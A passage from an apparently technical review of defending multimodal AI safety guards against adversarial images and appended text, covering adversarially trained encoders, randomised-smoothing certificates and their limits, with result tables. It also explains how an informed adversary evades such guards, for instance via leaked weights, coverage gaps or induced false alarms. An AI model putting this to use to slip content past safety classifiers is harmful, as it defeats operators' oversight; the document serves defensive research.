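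A secret key lies between these cases. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier that transforms its input using a key. It assumes a grey-box setting, in which the adversary knows the architecture and the training data and can see the output for any input, but cannot directly access the part that holds the key. The proposal covers only this setting, so it offers no assurance if the key leaks while still in use.

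Operators can also keep a model's trained weights secret and replace them if they leak. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) tests whether altered inputs that work against one version of a model also work against its replacement. It makes the versions differ by adding hidden data during training, by default an amount equal to 20% of the original examples in one class. If several versions leak, an adversary can look for what they have in common, which the next version may also share.

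| Secret | What an outsider can learn about it | How the operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers for one request | The range they come from | Draw new ones for the next request |
| Key for a fixed transformation | Possibly something, from many verdicts | Choose a new key and probably retrain the classifier |
| Fine-tuned weights | An approximation, from a surrogate | Retrain the guard and test it again |
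| Training data | Its likely categories and public sources | Collect new data and retrain the guard |
| List of categories | Most of it, from the published policy | Change the policy itself |
| Widely used public encoder | All of it, once identified | Switch encoders and retrain the classifier |

A widely used encoder meets neither of Carlini and colleagues' conditions. Its weights are already public, and if the operator switches to another popular encoder, adversaries can download that one too.

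## Training encoders to resist small changes

Switching to another public encoder helps more if the new one is hard to mislead even for an attacker who has downloaded it. The main way to make such an encoder is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to be as hard as possible within a perturbation budget, so that small changes have less effect on its output.

### The inner and outer steps

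Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average error on the training examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average error on the hardest allowed version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the error, and $\delta$ is a change that moves no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner step (the max) searches for the change that most increases the current model's error. The outer step (the min) updates the parameters so that the model answers correctly despite that change. Training alternates between the two because each update affects which changes increase the error most.

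With a linear score, the most damaging change moves every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. In the earlier example of an image with 150,528 values, this lowers the score by 0.59 at a budget of 1/255 and by 4.7 at 8/255. Ordinary training does little to prevent this weakness, because a model can classify unaltered images accurately by combining thousands of faint pixel patterns. In adversarial training, patterns that a change within the budget can erase or reverse are no longer useful, so relying on stronger features, such as the shapes of objects, works better.

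Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy, because its inner step uses all the model's parameters and so trains the model against an adversary with full knowledge of it. In the toy detector, this training makes the adversary's best direction less damaging, so someone who later downloads the weights can still calculate that direction but gains less from it. Secrecy instead makes the adversary's estimate of the direction less accurate.

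For a deep network, the software can only approximate the inner step, by taking a few small steps that each raise the error while staying within the budget. Malik and colleagues used three steps at a budget of 4/255, so each update takes roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary one. Extra steps made little difference. Their model's average caption score under a strong test was 42.1 after training with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five. An approximate search can also allow gradient masking, so adversarially trained models still need strong adaptive tests.

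### Retraining CLIP

Three earlier methods, TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP, start from the finished CLIP encoder and fine-tune it on altered images. They differ in what they treat as the right answer. TeCoA uses labels, so an altered picture of a beagle should still have an embedding close to that of the text "a photo of a beagle". FARE needs no labels, because its target is the embedding that the original CLIP encoder, $\varphi_0$, gives the unaltered image:

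$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\|^2\right].$$

Sim-CLIP also works without labels and keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's.

Fu and Zhang report results for TeCoA and FARE on nine image classification datasets, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. On average, the original CLIP correctly classified 59.6% of clean images and 2.4% of altered ones. TeCoA raised accuracy on altered images to 21.1% but cut clean accuracy to 33.9%. FARE reached 17.8% on altered images and 46.6% on clean ones, losing about half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA.

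In the same comparison, defences that need no training did better than either. One of these, COLA, moves an altered image's embedding back towards the text embeddings of the candidate classes. It averaged 46.2% on altered images with no loss on clean ones. The comparison may favour COLA, because Fu and Zhang don't say whether the adversary accounted for the correction step, whereas a white-box test of a retrained encoder automatically accounts for the retraining.

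FARE and Sim-CLIP stay close to CLIP so that a language model or classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings can use theirs without retraining. But CLIP's embeddings partly reflect faint patterns that a small change to the image can erase. FARE's objective trains the new encoder to reproduce that part of the embedding too, even from an altered image in which the patterns are gone. An encoder that didn't have to match CLIP could ignore these patterns. Malik and colleagues argue that having to match CLIP limits how robust such encoders can become, and in June 2026 they reported results without that requirement.

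### A cheap test for choosing an encoder

Without the requirement, an encoder's embeddings may be so unlike CLIP's that a language model can't make good use of them. Training a full multimodal model on each candidate would settle the matter but costs a lot. Malik and colleagues first try something much cheaper. They keep CLIP's encoder $\varphi_c$ and the robust encoder $\varphi_r$ fixed, and train only a matrix $W$ that maps one set of embeddings onto the other:

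$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\varphi_c(x_i),\, W\varphi_r(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. (The paper's appendix gives a version with squared distance in place of the cosine.) The mapped embeddings can then classify pictures by their closest caption, as CLIP does, and the team measures how well they do so under a white-box test at 1/255.

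A matrix can rotate and stretch the robust encoder's embeddings, but it can't restore distinctions missing from them. A good score therefore suggests that the encoder's arrangement of pictures already resembles one based on their captions.

The published results cover six robust encoders. Two large ones, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well across many datasets. Their developers had trained them adversarially on captioned images from the web, and then on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The other four, trained only on ImageNet, did noticeably worse. The team then built full models with both AdvXL encoders and one of the ImageNet-only encoders, and the AdvXL models again did better. This agrees with the test's prediction, but the comparison covers only three encoders, which also differ in size.

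### Results in a full model

For the main comparison, the researchers trained LLaVA with each encoder in the same two stages. The first stage trains a small projection layer that passes embeddings to the language model. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the projection layer and the language model together on questions and answers about images. The table shows average CIDEr, the captioning score, over two datasets and average accuracy over four question sets. The altered images come from the researchers' strongest white-box test at 8/255.

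| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, altered | Questions, clean | Questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet only) | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
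| CLIP, with adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is an AdvXL-style encoder trained only on captioned web images, without the ImageNet stage. On altered images it beat FARE, the better of the two fine-tuned versions of CLIP, by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of question-answering accuracy. It also beat FARE on clean images, where it scored only 4.2 CIDEr points and 2.7 percentage points below the original CLIP. FARE is the same size, so extra capacity doesn't explain the result. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, matched CLIP's CIDEr score on clean images and reached 44.2 on altered ones.

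Malik and colleagues blame FARE's lower scores on the requirement to stay close to CLIP. Their table only partly supports this, because the encoders also differ in their training data. FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a far larger and more varied web-scale dataset. Like AdvXLCLIP-L, ViT-B/16 never had to match CLIP, yet it did worse than FARE, so dropping the requirement isn't enough by itself. Separating the two causes would require training an encoder with FARE's objective on the web-scale dataset.

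An operator who had seen only a weaker white-box test with the same budget would have badly overestimated FARE. Its average caption score under that test was 39.0, three times its score under the stronger test in the table. AdvXLCLIP-L's score also fell under the stronger test, from 64.1 to 41.6, but it kept a much larger share.

### Training the rest of the model

The researchers then applied the min-max objective to the whole multimodal model during instruction tuning, keeping the encoder fixed. In the inner step, they searched for the image change that most disrupted the model's written answer. In the outer step, they updated the projection layer and the language model.

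With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised scores on altered images by a further 1.9 CIDEr points for captioning and 4.3 percentage points for question answering, and lowered clean scores by 4.0 points and 2.4 percentage points. The question-answering gain was measured on 2,000 questions and is probably real. The captioning gain is so small that a second training run might not reproduce it. Adversarial training in both stages was no better overall than in the second alone. Updating the encoder as well cut the captioning score on altered images from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because the short extra training undid some of what the encoder had learned from much more data.

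The same procedure failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. On clean images, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Both scores on altered images ended at zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that this kind of training requires a robust encoder. A likely reason is that a small change to an image can make CLIP's embedding of a dog look like its embedding of a bus. The outer step then teaches the language model to write "dog" when it receives the embedding of a bus, which makes its answers about real buses worse.

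FARE and TeCoA make CLIP somewhat more robust by adversarially training the encoder itself. The earlier failure came from training only the parts behind a fragile encoder. Guards like OmniGuard, whose developers train a small classifier on top of a fixed public model, could fail the same way. Adversarial training of the classifier alone could raise its error rates on ordinary content and still give no protection.

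Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one doesn't help much. In a separate experiment on one captioning dataset, a model with AdvXL-G scored 75.6 on images altered by up to 8/255. A model with both AdvXL-G and CLIP scored 10.9, barely more than the 8.4 of a model with CLIP alone. The adversary needed to corrupt only one of the two sets of embeddings, so a guard developer who wants the protection has to replace the old encoder.

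### Toxic replies and side effects

Malik and colleagues also tested whether robust encoders make it harder to manipulate a model into producing harmful output. They combined altered images with about 1,200 text prompts known to draw toxic replies, and counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. None of the models had special training for this.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic replies at 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 128/255 |
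|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The model in the bottom row gave half to two-thirds fewer toxic replies than the one with CLIP. FARE did better than CLIP at the smallest budget but worse at the largest. All of these budgets are well above the 4/255 used to train FARE and the bottom model.

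The counts of toxic replies are probably too low, at least for CLIP. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the highest possible count can't fall as the budget grows, yet CLIP's count fell from 573 to 503. The results also include no count for unaltered images, so it is unclear how many of the remaining toxic replies came from the prompts alone.

Average caption scores understate how much some side effects matter for a guard. A guard often has to tell whether a particular object is present, and on a benchmark that tests this, the model's F1 fell from 86.4% with CLIP to 83.4% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1% with FARE. A guard also has to read words in screenshots, and accuracy on questions about text in clean images fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

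Robust encoders can also perform worse on ordinary low-quality images. Going from a mild to a severe loss of contrast lowered the caption score by 31% with CLIP and by 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For fog, the drops were 14% and 61%. AdvXLCLIP-L was slightly steadier than CLIP under random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Adversarial training prepares a model for tiny changes to individual pixels, but a loss of contrast shifts the whole image by far more than the perturbation budget. A guard that screens dim or hazy photographs would need a separate check for this weakness.

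### Encoders that join many media

Adversarially training a whole encoder for every medium would take a lot of compute. Liao and colleagues propose a method they call calibration, which takes less compute, for encoders such as UniBind that map several media into one embedding space. They leave the encoder $\varphi$ fixed and, for each medium, train a small network $h$, called a head, to correct the encoder's embeddings.

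Training has two stages. In the first, the head learns to reproduce the encoder's embeddings of clean inputs by minimising

$$\|h(\varphi(x)) - \varphi(x)\|^2,$$

so that it starts out changing almost nothing. In the second, it trains on altered inputs at a budget of 8/255. The team compared three objectives for this stage. One pulls the embedding of an altered input towards that of the clean original. The category objective pulls it towards a fixed point that represents the correct category. The contrastive objective pulls together embeddings of inputs from the same category, clean or altered, and pushes other embeddings apart. The heads contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, and all the training took under 100 hours on a single graphics card.

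The table shows UniBind's classification accuracy in per cent, with altered inputs at 8/255.

| Medium | Original, clean | Original, altered | Category objective, clean | Category objective, altered | Contrastive objective, clean | Contrastive objective, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 0.3 | 63.8 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 5.3 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 13.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
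| Point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 61.5 | 49.6 | 34.8 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 | 0.2 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 83.5 | 17.6 |
| Sounds | 70.6 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 48.3 | 63.5 | 15.1 |

The contrastive objective reduces accuracy slightly on clean images and sounds but a lot on point clouds. The category objective scores best on most altered inputs but loses 19 points on clean images and 31 on sounds.

These results seem to contradict the failure with CLIP, since here too the encoder is fragile and only the parts behind it change. But the scores for altered inputs are hard to trust. With the category objective, the model classified altered thermal images with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for clean ones. A real worst-case test can't give higher accuracy on altered inputs than on clean ones, because an adversary can always leave the input alone. Accuracy also rose with the budget, from 93.0% at 2/255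 to 98.6%, which fails the check in Carlini and colleagues' guide that errors should rise with the budget.

The most likely explanation is that the test inputs were aimed at the original encoder, not the encoder with its new head. The thermal dataset has only two classes, so a head could learn to recognise the traces of an alteration and reverse the answer. Larger alterations would leave clearer traces. If so, the table shows how well calibration works against an adversary who knows the public encoder but not the head, and is only weak evidence about one who has both. Even in this easier test, no objective got above 5.3% on altered ImageNet images at 8/255, which fits the view that a small head can't repair a fragile image encoder.

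Calibration may still suit an operator who keeps the head private and replaces it regularly, since a new head takes a few hours to train for most media. Testing attacks designed for the calibrated system would show how much protection remains after a leak.

### From assistants to guards

These experiments measure captions, answers, toxic replies and the classification of ordinary objects. They don't measure a guard's miss rate, so the benefit for a guard has to be estimated from the embeddings.

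In the noise tests of the previous section, the average cosine between altered and clean embeddings was 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 in the model with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning. For embeddings of length 1, those correspond to shifts of 0.97 and 0.32. Suppose a guard's decision boundary is 0.3 away, as in the toy detector. A shift of 0.97 crosses the boundary if its cosine with the most direct path there is at least 0.31, while a shift of 0.32 needs a cosine of about 0.95. With the more robust encoder, the adversary would therefore have to move the embedding almost straight toward the boundary. However, the figures are averages and come from changes meant to spoil captions. Changes designed for a guard might move the embedding further toward the boundary.

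A fairly simple direct test would be to build two guards that differ only in their encoder, set their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, and repeat Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision on both. A developer could also train the guard itself with the min-max objective, with $\ell$ measuring wrong verdicts, preferably starting from a robust encoder.

This training gives only partial protection. Even at 8/255, a small perturbation budget, the best model in the main table lost more than half its caption score.

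The protection also depends on the encoder's training data. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, FARE kept 63% of its clean accuracy on altered pictures of everyday objects but only 13% on aircraft models. Similar aircraft differ in fine details that are easy to disturb, but FARE's training on ImageNet may also have left it less resistant to changes in pictures of unfamiliar subjects. If so, an informed adversary could look for unsafe content unlike anything in the encoder's adversarial training. Developers could include unsafe images in that training, although the classifier would still have gaps in its own coverage.

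## Proving that a verdict cannot flip

A stronger attack may still defeat an adversarially trained encoder that does well in tests. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size, called the certified radius, can flip the verdict.

Randomised smoothing changes how the guard reaches its verdict, which makes such a proof possible for any network, even one without a useful Lipschitz constant.

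### Voting over noisy copies

A smoothed guard makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and runs the original guard on all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the original guard calls a noisy copy unsafe. The smoothed guard flags the image if $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, this is a majority vote.

Suppose an adversary changes the image by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. This shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\varepsilon$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a picture drawn from one could nearly as easily have come from the other. The guard's verdict depends only on the picture, so $p$ can't change much.

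To make this exact, the proof looks for the worst possible guard. Of all guards that flag a share $p$ of the original's copies, it finds the one that flags the fewest copies of the altered image. By a statistical theorem from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this guard says "safe" exactly where the shift raises the probability of a copy landing the most. Even this guard still flags a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

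Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of that function. The unsafe verdict holds as long as this share stays above $\tau$, which gives the certified radius:

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, a change of length 1 leaves at least 61% of the copies flagged. With a majority vote, the radius is 1.28. If the guard instead flags an image when as few as 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe ($\tau = 0.000046$), the radius grows to about 5.19.

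The formula doesn't depend on what the adversary knows, so someone who has the encoder's weights, the training data, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ still can't flip the verdict with a change smaller than $r$. Only the random numbers need to stay unpredictable, because an adversary who knew them in advance could design a change to fool those particular copies instead of the long-run average.

These radii are small by the usual standard for images. A change of length 1.28, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by less than one step of 1/255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would take a radius of about 12.2. More noise would increase the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but noise with $\sigma = 1$ is as large as the whole range from black to white and obscures the picture too much for a guard to flag it reliably.

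### How many copies it takes

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. Even if the guard flags all 10,000 sampled copies, the lower bound on $p$ at 99% confidence is only about 0.99954.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, worked out how much radius a smaller sample costs. They smoothed a complete system, in which a multimodal model answers a prompt about each noisy copy and a second model labels the answers harmful or harmless. If $p$ is at least 0.7 for nearly all inputs, the average radius with $n$ copies, as a share of what unlimited copies would give, is about

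$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$z$ depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 for the 99.9% they used. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In their test on LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies did give about half the radius that 10,000 gave. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

The proof covers only the smoothed guard, not the ordinary one, so an operator has to make noisy copies of each request and run the vote on them.

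### Limiting how far an embedding can turn

Xia and colleagues smooth the encoder instead of the verdict, so that one bound can serve different classifiers. Their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, scales the embedding of each noisy copy to length 1 and averages them. How well this works depends on how steady the encoder $\varphi$ already is under noise, which they measure as

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi(x + \text{noise}),\, \varphi(x))\big]\Big).$$

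$S$ is 1 if noise never turns the embedding. Because $S$ always lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, the argument for verdicts carries over. For any change of length up to $\varepsilon$, the smoothed embedding of the altered image and the ordinary embedding of the clean one satisfy

$$\cos \ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

If $S = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = \sigma$, the cosine is at least 0.48, so the embedding can turn by at most about 61 degrees. If $\varepsilon = \sigma/2$, the cosine is at least about 0.75, which limits the turn to about 42 degrees.

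Most encoders are not very stable under noise, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network in front of the encoder and another behind it to correct the embedding. They train both networks on 5,000 images and leave the encoder unchanged. The table shows results at $\sigma = 0.5$ for CLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder from Google. Here the certified radius is the distance within which the cosine provably stays at 0.5 or higher.

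| Encoder | Average radius, no added networks | Average radius, with them | Images certified at 0.25, with them | Images certified at 0.5, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Even SigLIP 2's average of 0.514 allows only about a third of one colour step per value on a 224 by 224 image. The encoders can probably withstand more. When Xia and colleagues searched for damaging changes with full access to the protected CLIP, 98% of images kept a cosine above 0.5 at distance 2, and 5.4% did at distance 8. For most images, the real limit lies between the proven distance and the distance at which the search found a damaging change.

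A guard needs a stable verdict more than a stable embedding. For a classifier that picks the closest of several category embeddings, let $\gamma$ be the highest cosine between the image's embedding and any point on the decision boundary. The category can't change while the bound stays above $\gamma$, so the certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

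With $S = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, an image well away from the boundary ($\gamma = 0.5$) has a radius of 0.49, while one closer to it ($\gamma = 0.8$) has 0.18.

On 50 ImageNet categories, the average radius was 0.82 for CLIP and 1.14 for SigLIP 2, close to the 0.83 and 1.23 from smoothing the whole classifier. When matching photographs to captions, SigLIP 2's average radius for the top caption was at most 0.141, because many captions are nearly alike and the boundaries between them are close. A guard may also have small radii on borderline content, since a safe and an unsafe version of a scene can differ in one small object.

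Xia and colleagues also put smoothed encoders into multimodal models, using eight noisy copies per image, and tested the models on three kinds of altered image at a budget of 16/255. On the altered images, smoothing raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 1–3% to 63–71% at captioning and from 4–8% to 85–87% at classification, with no loss on clean images for either task. It raised OpenFlamingo's captioning accuracy from 1–16% to 57–61% on altered images but lowered it from 81% to 78% on clean ones. Going from one noisy copy to eight increased LLaVA's captioning time from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds per image.

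These test results are not certificates, because eight copies are too few for a useful confidence bound and the perturbation budget is far beyond the certified radii. The adversary had access to the encoder and both added networks, but the attacks ran with their original settings, so an attack designed to account for the averaging might be more effective. At 32/255, LLaVA's classification accuracy was only 35.2%.

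### One certificate for image and text

All these certificates assume that the adversary changes only the image. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a guard against an adversary who changes the image and also appends text to the prompt.

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, so in the part of the prompt where an adversary could add text, the software swaps each token for a random one with probability $\beta$ (0.25 in most of the tests). Smoothing the text alone gives a text budget, which is the number of added tokens that provably can't change the verdict.

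Certifying the image and the text separately does not guarantee that a verdict will hold when both change. Suppose a guard flags 90% of an input's noisy copies and the threshold for an unsafe verdict is 50%. One proof shows that no permitted text change can bring the share below 60%, and another shows the same for image changes. But the image proof assumes a starting share of 90%. If a text change has already lowered the share to 60%, the proof guarantees only that a permitted image change will leave it above about 22%, so the verdict could flip.

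Applying one bound after the other like this is valid but pessimistic, because it assumes one worst guard for the text step and possibly a different one for the image step. Delattre and colleagues find the single guard that is worst for both changes together. For each possible noisy text $z$, let $\gamma(z)$ now be the probability of getting $z$ from the altered text divided by the probability of getting it from the original. The software first finds the number $t$ that satisfies

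$$\sum_z P(z \mid \text{original})\,\Phi(a_z) = p, \qquad a_z = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln t - \ln \gamma(z)\big).$$

This picks out the worst guard among those that flag a share $p$ of the original's copies. The share it flags after both changes is

$$\sum_z P(z \mid \text{altered})\,\Phi\!\left(a_z - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

If this exceeds $\tau$ for every text change within the budget, the unsafe verdict is provably stable. When the text is unaltered, $\gamma(z)$ is always 1 and the result is the ordinary image formula.

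The image noise also makes the calculation easier. With text alone, the left side of the first equation would rise in jumps as $t$ grows and might skip over $p$. With image noise it rises smoothly, so there is exactly one solution, which can be found by repeatedly halving an interval. The noise affects all tokens in the same way, so additions of the same length give the same result and the software doesn't have to try every one.

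### The test on LLaVA-Guard

Delattre and colleagues tried the method on LLaVA-Guard, an open guard model, using memes whose picture and text are unsafe only in combination. They started from a public collection of hateful memes, discarded those whose text the guard classified as unsafe, and used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures. They kept 400 memes whose picture and text the guard classified as safe separately but unsafe together. A certificate for either part alone would be useless for these memes, since it would only show that a "safe" verdict cannot flip.

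The guard's own verdicts defined this set, so it contains no unsafe memes that the guard misses. The main comparison used only 100 items from the set, each of which at least one of the methods could certify.

| Method | Mean image radius | Mean text budget (added tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

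The joint certificate therefore loses little compared with the separate ones, at least on items selected for being certifiable. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark of 1,680 samples, just 7.5% were unsafe only when image and text were combined. For those samples, the mean image radius was 3.37 and the mean text budget was 3.62 tokens.

The method quickly fails as the adversary adds more tokens. At an image distance of 0.5, it certified 36–38% of items against three added tokens. Against five or more, it certified almost nothing, even with the image unchanged. This is because the proof can rely only on copies in which noise has replaced every added token, since only those look the same whatever the adversary wrote. With $\beta = 0.25$, that happens in 25% of copies for one token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five. For a large vocabulary, certification therefore requires the guard to flag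 more than about 75%, 98.4% and 99.9% of the original's copies in these three cases. 10,000 sampled copies are too few to demonstrate a share above 99.954%, so the method can't certify an item against six added tokens at this setting.

More text noise extends the budget but leaves fewer items with any certificate:

| Chance of replacing a token ($\beta$) | Items certified | Mean text budget |
|---|---|---|
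| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 |

The results are much worse if the adversary can change words anywhere in the prompt. The mean text budget drops to 0.33 tokens, and the smoothed guard's accuracy is about 33% when noise affects the whole prompt, compared with 91% when it affects only added text. Part of this difficulty is inherent in language, because changing one word can change what a meme means and therefore which verdict is correct. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a caption in which changing "love" to "hate" can flip the verdict.

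Certifying one item takes about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card, nearly all of it spent running the guard on 10,000 copies at several text budgets. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would need about 5,800 cards to certify every request. A faster version takes 44 seconds but gives smaller guarantees. In the reported comparison, the mean image radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55.

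### What the low threshold costs

In these tests, the smoothed guard flags an item if more than 0.0046% (about one in 21,700) of its noisy copies look unsafe. Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work on text. They describe it as conservative, which is true for catching unsafe content, but it also flags harmless items that would easily pass a majority vote, such as one that looks unsafe in one noisy copy out of a thousand.

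Random words make such accidents likely. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token has about a 0.0008% chance of appearing in a given noisy position. If six of them could make a harmless request look unsafe, noise in that one position would be enough to flag it. With eight noisy positions, one such token would be enough.

The low threshold also accounts for more than half of every image-only certified radius for an unsafe verdict. It adds $3.91\sigma$ compared with a majority vote, while $p$ can add at most $3.31\sigma$ with a sample of 10,000 copies. The threshold subtracts the same $3.91\sigma$ from the radius of a safe verdict. The table shows both effects at $\sigma = 1$, for an unsafe image with 90% of its copies flagged and a harmless one with 0.001% flagged.

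| Threshold $\tau$ | Radius of the unsafe verdict | Radius of the safe verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 2.56 | 2.98 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 4.37 | 1.17 |
| 0.000046 | 5.19 | 0.35 |

An adversary who wants to cause false alarms, like the one Shi and colleagues considered, would therefore find it much easier to get harmless images flagged as unsafe.

Passing content as safe is also slow. To show with 99% confidence that an item's score is below 0.000046, the guard must examine about 100,000 copies and flag none. At the speed reported for image noise alone, that takes about 26 minutes on an H100.

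The certificate held against the paper's own attack because its threshold was high. The attack targeted the smoothed guard on 20 items, with changes inside the certified budgets. It reached a "safe" share of about 74%, if the reported percentage is an average over noisy copies. A majority vote would have passed a typical item at that share, but violating the certificate required a share above 99.995%.

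The threshold also complicates a comparison with MMCert, an earlier certified defence that shows the guard random parts of each input instead of adding noise. Delattre and colleagues report that none of the 100 items exceeded the threshold when MMCert kept half of each input, yet the average unsafe share was 12%. That is about 2,600 times 0.0046%, so the comparison must have used a much higher threshold for MMCert. It therefore can't show which method is better under equal conditions.

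A low threshold also makes a result from Seferis and colleagues inapplicable. They prove that a majority-vote certificate remains valid despite errors by the model that labels the replies, provided that the model errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. With a threshold of 0.0046%, a labelling model that wrongly called 1% of harmless replies harmful would cause practically every conversation to be flagged.

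Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless items. An evaluator could easily measure it by running the smoothed guard on ordinary memes at several thresholds, then report it next to the certified radius.

### Certified, but not necessarily secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Without disputing the proofs, they object mainly that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict but doesn't show whether the current verdict is right. They describe a classifier that returns the same answer with 75% probability for every input, so that all its verdicts are certified but uninformative.

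A certificate also can't show whether someone has already tampered with an image. The operator sees only the version that arrives, and an altered image that passes as safe can have its own certified radius. But if that radius is 1, no image within a distance of 1 would have been flagged, so if tampering is why this one passed, the change must have been larger than 1.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an adversary by narrowing down where a successful change might lie, so they want only trusted people to have access to them. They worry more broadly that operators will drop other precautions because of words like "guaranteed", which they call security theatre. They suggest that a missing certificate may be the most useful signal at present. An operator could, for example, send items without one to a human reviewer.

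The paper grants that partial protection has some benefit but argues that the false confidence it creates is likely to outweigh that benefit. That depends on how operators behave, which the paper does not measure. The risk is easier to manage if the operator publishes the certified radius, the type of change it covers, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

The most important limit for a guardrail is that each certificate covers only small changes to a particular input, so certificates for known content don't help close a coverage gap. An operator can prove that a known unsafe image will stay flagged after any small change, which helps against people who re-upload altered copies. But a new photograph of the same subject is a different input. If its colour values typically differ from the old one's by a fifth of the full range, the distance between the two 224 by 224 images is about 78,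 roughly 20 times the mean radius in the LLaVA-Guard test. Similarly, a certificate against three added tokens doesn't cover someone who rewrites the whole request.

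## Widening what the guard is trained on

The direct remedy for a coverage gap is to collect examples of the missing kind and train on them, since certificates can't close it. An adversary who knows the old training data can still list its gaps, but the list goes out of date as the developer fills the gaps.

The developer measures the miss rate for each kind of content, collects examples of the weakest kind, retrains the guard and tests it again. The retest should include fresh examples of the kind just added, to show whether the new data helped, and kinds that the developer deliberately kept out of training. An informed adversary will next try content that nobody thought to collect, and results on the kinds kept out of training suggest how the guard will handle it.

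### Finding the weakest kind

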